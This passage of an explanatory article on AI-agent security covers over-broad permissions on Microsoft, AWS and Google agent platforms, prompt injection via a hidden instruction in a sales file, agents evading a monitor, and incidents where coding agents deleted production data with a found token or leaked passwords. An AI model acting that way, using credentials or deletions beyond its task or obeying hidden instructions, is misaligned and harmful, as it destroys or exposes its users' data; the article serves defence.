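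An agent can still hide from a genuine helper by clearing its environment variables, and Steele notes that the agent could also detach the command from its own process. Steele designed the demonstration "more for improving operations, rather than locking things down", and says that an AI wrote all the code, which Steele hasn't reviewed closely.

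## Flaws found in these systems and harm done with valid access

Security researchers have found permissions in Microsoft's, AWS's and Google's agent platforms that gave more access than customers would expect. A vendor can fix such a flaw by narrowing the permission. Agents have also deleted databases and exposed passwords using credentials that worked as designed, and this kind of damage is harder to prevent.

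### Powerful permissions that Entra still allows

Microsoft prevents agents from holding the most powerful directory roles and some Graph permissions. To find out which permissions agents can still get, Compass Security tried to give an agent identity 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Entra refused 97 and allowed 944. Many permissions do little harm, but Compass classed six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous.

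Some of the six have much the same effect as permissions that Microsoft blocks. For example, Entra doesn't let an agent have the main permission for managing all applications, but it allows a similar one that lets the agent add credentials to them. An agent also can't be a Global Administrator, but it can hold a permission that lets it give someone else that role. Microsoft blocks permissions by name, so it has to find every other permission that leads to the same result.

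Compass also ran about 460 tests of who can change blueprints, blueprint principals and agent identities. Only 60 succeeded. Two older roles for managing applications gave no control over agents, and sponsors could only add more sponsors. But a blueprint's owner, or anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role, could make every change that Compass tried on the blueprint, including adding a credential.

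Because a blueprint is a shared trust boundary, an attacker who takes over its owner's account can act as all of its agents. If one of those agents holds a dangerous permission, an attacker could take control of the whole tenant through a junior developer's account. Compass recommends protecting blueprint owners' accounts like other highly privileged accounts when their agents have powerful permissions.

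The research took about two weeks and left out Conditional Access, so a company's own login rules might block some of what Compass did. Microsoft may also have changed some of these permissions since.

### An administrator role that reached ordinary applications

Microsoft designed the Agent ID Administrator role to manage only agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that, during the preview, people with this role could also take over ordinary service principals, such as those that run security tools or deploy software. If one of these was a Global Administrator, taking it over gave them the same power.

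Silverfort, an identity security company, thinks the flaw arose because Microsoft built agent identities on top of service principals. A permission meant for agent identities also worked on ordinary service principals. Entra's admin screens also didn't mark the role as privileged, although the documentation did, so an administrator might have assigned it without much thought.

About 99% of the customer tenants Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal, but few companies had started using the role. Silverfort reported the flaw on March 1, 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out a fix on April 9. Silverfort published its findings two weeks later, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID’s New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused* (2026).

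### Default permissions on AWS and Google Cloud

AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore can create an agent's IAM role automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the role's permissions covered the whole AWS account instead of just that agent. If a developer used the toolkit for the reporting agent and the personnel department ran an agent in the same account, an attacker who took over the reporting agent could download the personnel agent's code, read or alter its stored conversations, and call it.

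AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. According to *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026), the toolkit still created the role in June 2026, seven months after Unit 42 reported the problem.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a similar default in Google's Agent Engine, the earlier name for Agent Runtime. Agents there ran under a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages. Code inside an agent could obtain the service agent's credentials and use them to read every storage bucket in the customer's project. The credentials also gave access to some of Google's private software images. Their scopes included Gmail and Google Drive, but they gave no access to mail or files without matching permissions, which Google doesn't grant by default.

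The OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) dates the disclosure to March 31, 2026. Unit 42 describes tests with an agent it deployed itself, not an attack on a customer. Google has since changed its deployment process and documentation, and it advises customers to run each agent under a separate service account with only the permissions that agent needs.

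XM Cyber, another security company, found two ways for someone with minimal permissions in Vertex AI, Google's AI platform, to take over highly privileged service agents. Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

Microsoft's fix protected every customer at once, while a warning in the documentation protects only those who read it. Developers who rely on a starter toolkit are probably among the least likely to replace its roles.

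### Deletions with valid credentials

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies and hosted the database on Railway, a cloud provider. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's computer and decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable step. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. Railway later recovered the data.

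PocketOS's founder, quoted by The Daily WTF, says the company created the token only to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. Abdelwahab confirms that the token covered the whole account and concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind of token to choose.

A separate identity for the agent wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the agent used a token it had found. A gateway wouldn't have helped either unless the company had also blocked direct calls to Railway. A token that could only manage domains would have stopped the agent, and so would a vault that kept the token out of its reach. Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but these don't necessarily restrict what can be done there, so a token for the production project might still have been able to delete its database.

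Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that deletions through its API now take effect only after 48 hours, a delay the dashboard already had. This remedy works even when an agent has too much access. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS and Railway are also working together on better tools.

An outage at AWS in December 2025 led to a dispute over whether to blame the AI or its permissions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report that Kiro, AWS's coding tool, caused a 13-hour outage. AWS's AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon blames user error. It says someone had misconfigured a role, and any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It also says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending,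 in one of 39 regions. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts assign blame differently but support the same controls. A role without permission to delete the system would have prevented the outage, and a careful reviewer might have too. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A network perimeter wouldn't have helped, because the agent didn't need to send data anywhere.

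Amazon's comparison with human error is fair with respect to the role. But AWS itself points out that developers' broad permissions relied on human judgement as a safeguard, and that an agent inheriting those permissions lacks that judgement.

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. If the report is accurate, read-only access would have prevented the loss and a backup the agent couldn't reach would have made the season recoverable, whereas better authentication would not have helped.

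*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, a company that sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count can't show how often agents do harm, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble.

### Leaks through permitted channels

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, read the computer's environment variables instead, and exposed working passwords. Keeping the passwords in a vault, outside the agent's environment, would have prevented this. A network rule might not have, because an agent normally sends what it reads to its model over a connection the company has to allow.

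In *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, Corvin (2026) reported in September that coding agents had also put more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 technology companies into public code repositories. Some showed customer records. A list of allowed domains would not have stopped this if the agents needed the same site for their ordinary work. A rule that checks the details of each call could have stopped it, for example by refusing image uploads to public repositories.

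Cyberhaven, a data security company, tested five AI models in simulated business tasks where they had permission to publish. The agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). A vendor designed the tasks, so real rates could be much lower. Still, an agent with permission to publish can publish confidential text unless something checks the content, such as a filter or a person who approves each publication.

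### Whether access control can judge intent

An access token can show that an agent is allowed to delete a volume, but not that anyone wanted it deleted. Suppose the mailing agent makes two calls with the same token, recipient and text, one to send an email the employee requested and the other because of a hidden instruction. A rule based only on the call's contents would have to treat both the same way.

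Agents can also misread what a user wants even when no attacker is involved. Abdelwahab writes that, unlike a person who runs a command and knows why, an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran four agent products on 500 scenarios, about 7,500 runs in all, and counted how often the agents took actions nobody had requested. Claude Code did so in 0.0% of runs when the prompt said what it was authorized to do, and in 17.1% when that statement was removed.

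Companies should therefore state the limits of a task in the request, which costs almost nothing, although a hidden instruction can still override them.

Access control can't judge the intentions of people or agents. An employee who emails the sales figures to a competitor may pass every check. Companies accept this risk partly because they limit what each employee can reach and require a second signature for large payments. Similar controls can limit the damage from an agent if the company can turn enough of what the employee asks it to do into rules.

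Zhou and Zhang express this condition mathematically:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that put it into practice. E(M(P)) is every effect those controls allow, and α translates them into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The condition is that the controls must not allow anything the policy forbids.

A system can break this condition even if every component works. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but then issues a credential for sending email in general. The mail service checks the credential and finds it valid, so it would deliver the summary to Bob too.

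In the sales example, the scope `mail.send` has the same weakness, and the Cedar rule only limits the recipients to company addresses. A rule that names Anna and contains a hash of the approved text would allow only that email. But the employee can't approve the summary until the agent has written it, so the system has to ask again at that point.

Some researchers try to estimate intent instead. Task Shield checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a test of relevance that can't grant permission by itself. Agent-Sentry compares an agent's actions with its past behaviour. Rashidi reports that, in two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of the prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. At that rate, it would block about 49 of every 1,000 legitimate reports. That may be acceptable before an irreversible action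 but would be a nuisance at every step.

### The sales report with a hidden instruction

Suppose the employee asks for a summary of third-quarter sales for Anna, and the file on the drive contains a hidden instruction. The employee's account can edit the sales table, read the whole drive and email anyone. The table compares three levels of control for four possible instructions:

| Hidden instruction | Agent has all the employee's rights | Narrow rights and rules on arguments | Employee also approves the final email |
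|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the sales table | Succeeds | Fails, because the agent can only read | Fails for the same reason |
| Send the summary to an outside address | Succeeds | Fails, because of the recipient rule | Fails for the same reason |
| Add salaries from another file on the drive | Succeeds | Fails only if the drive token covers just the chosen file | Fails if the employee notices the salaries |
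| Report a fall in European sales as a rise | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails only if the employee checks the figures |

The last instruction supports the argument about intent. The agent reads the right table, opens the right file and writes to the right colleague, so it breaks no access rule, but the report is false. The other three support the case for narrow rights, which would stop the attacker from destroying or stealing data and leave only the option of misleading one person. That could still be expensive if Anna uses the report to set next year's prices.

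Approval helps most when the employee sees the exact text and recipient just before the email goes out, and doesn't also have to approve every database query.

### Changes between the check and the action

Even a careful approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. For example, an employee might approve a summary at 10:00, a colleague might edit it at 10:02, and the agent might send the edited version at 10:05. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, because the system checks one version and uses another. The system would catch the change if it stored a hash of the approved text with the approval and compared it with a hash of the current text just before sending.

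Agents are prone to such gaps because they may spend minutes planning between reading something and acting on it. Rashidi describes the first dedicated study of the problem in AI agents, which used 66 tasks. The defences it tested included rewriting prompts, watching for changes and combining the check and the action into one tool call. Together they reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. A later study found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents. These agents are exposed because a web page can change after they have decided what to click.

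Rashidi also confirmed two flaws of this general kind in Claude Code, both now fixed. Both could take effect when a user opened an untrusted project, before the user had agreed to trust it. One could let the project's code run, and the other could let data, including API keys, leave the computer.

MCP tools can create the same gap over a longer period. A client may check a tool's description when it first connects and keep trusting the tool even if the operator later changes what it does. Rashidi found that researchers study this problem separately from other time-of-check gaps, although checking again immediately before use could help with both.

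Revoking an agent's access has a similar limit. Zhou and Zhang point out that it can block the agent's next request but can't cancel one that a service has already accepted, or recall an email that has arrived. If the mail server doesn't respond, the mailing agent may be unable to determine whether Anna received the summary. An ordinary program can retry with the same request number, which lets the server detect a duplicate, but an agent may rewrite the email or switch tools before it retries, and the server may then treat the second attempt as new.

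### How well researchers have measured the controls

Rashidi's survey covers 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the security of coding agents and other AI agents. Five propose or evaluate ways to isolate an agent, and six propose access controls. None of these 11 papers tests an isolation system and an access control system against the same attacks, so a company can't use them to decide which to buy first or how much protection using both would add.

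In most of the papers, researchers also test defences against attacks they designed themselves. One access control system, the Open Agent Passport, reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, but this result assumes that nobody has compromised the system enforcing the policy. An isolation system reportedly intercepted every high-risk command in its own evaluation. These results show that the designs can work, but are weak evidence of how they would perform against someone trying to get around them.

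Rules that developers actually use have done much worse in tests. Researchers collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Such a list fails when its author overlooks a command that should be forbidden. The finding doesn't carry over directly to a gateway like AgentCore's, which refuses every call that no rule permits. Rules of that kind fail when they permit too much, as with the email rule that accepts two addresses.

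Rashidi found no study of how often people write incorrect access policies. This is a serious gap, because overly broad permissions contributed to the AWS outage and the deletion at PocketOS, and were the main flaw in the AgentCore toolkit. The survey is also limited because its search wasn't exhaustive and eight of its 17 categories contain only one paper.

Zhou and Zhang recommend that benchmarks measure what an agent's permissions allowed as well as what the agent did. Otherwise, the mailing agent would pass a test by writing only to Anna, even if its token allowed it to write to anyone.
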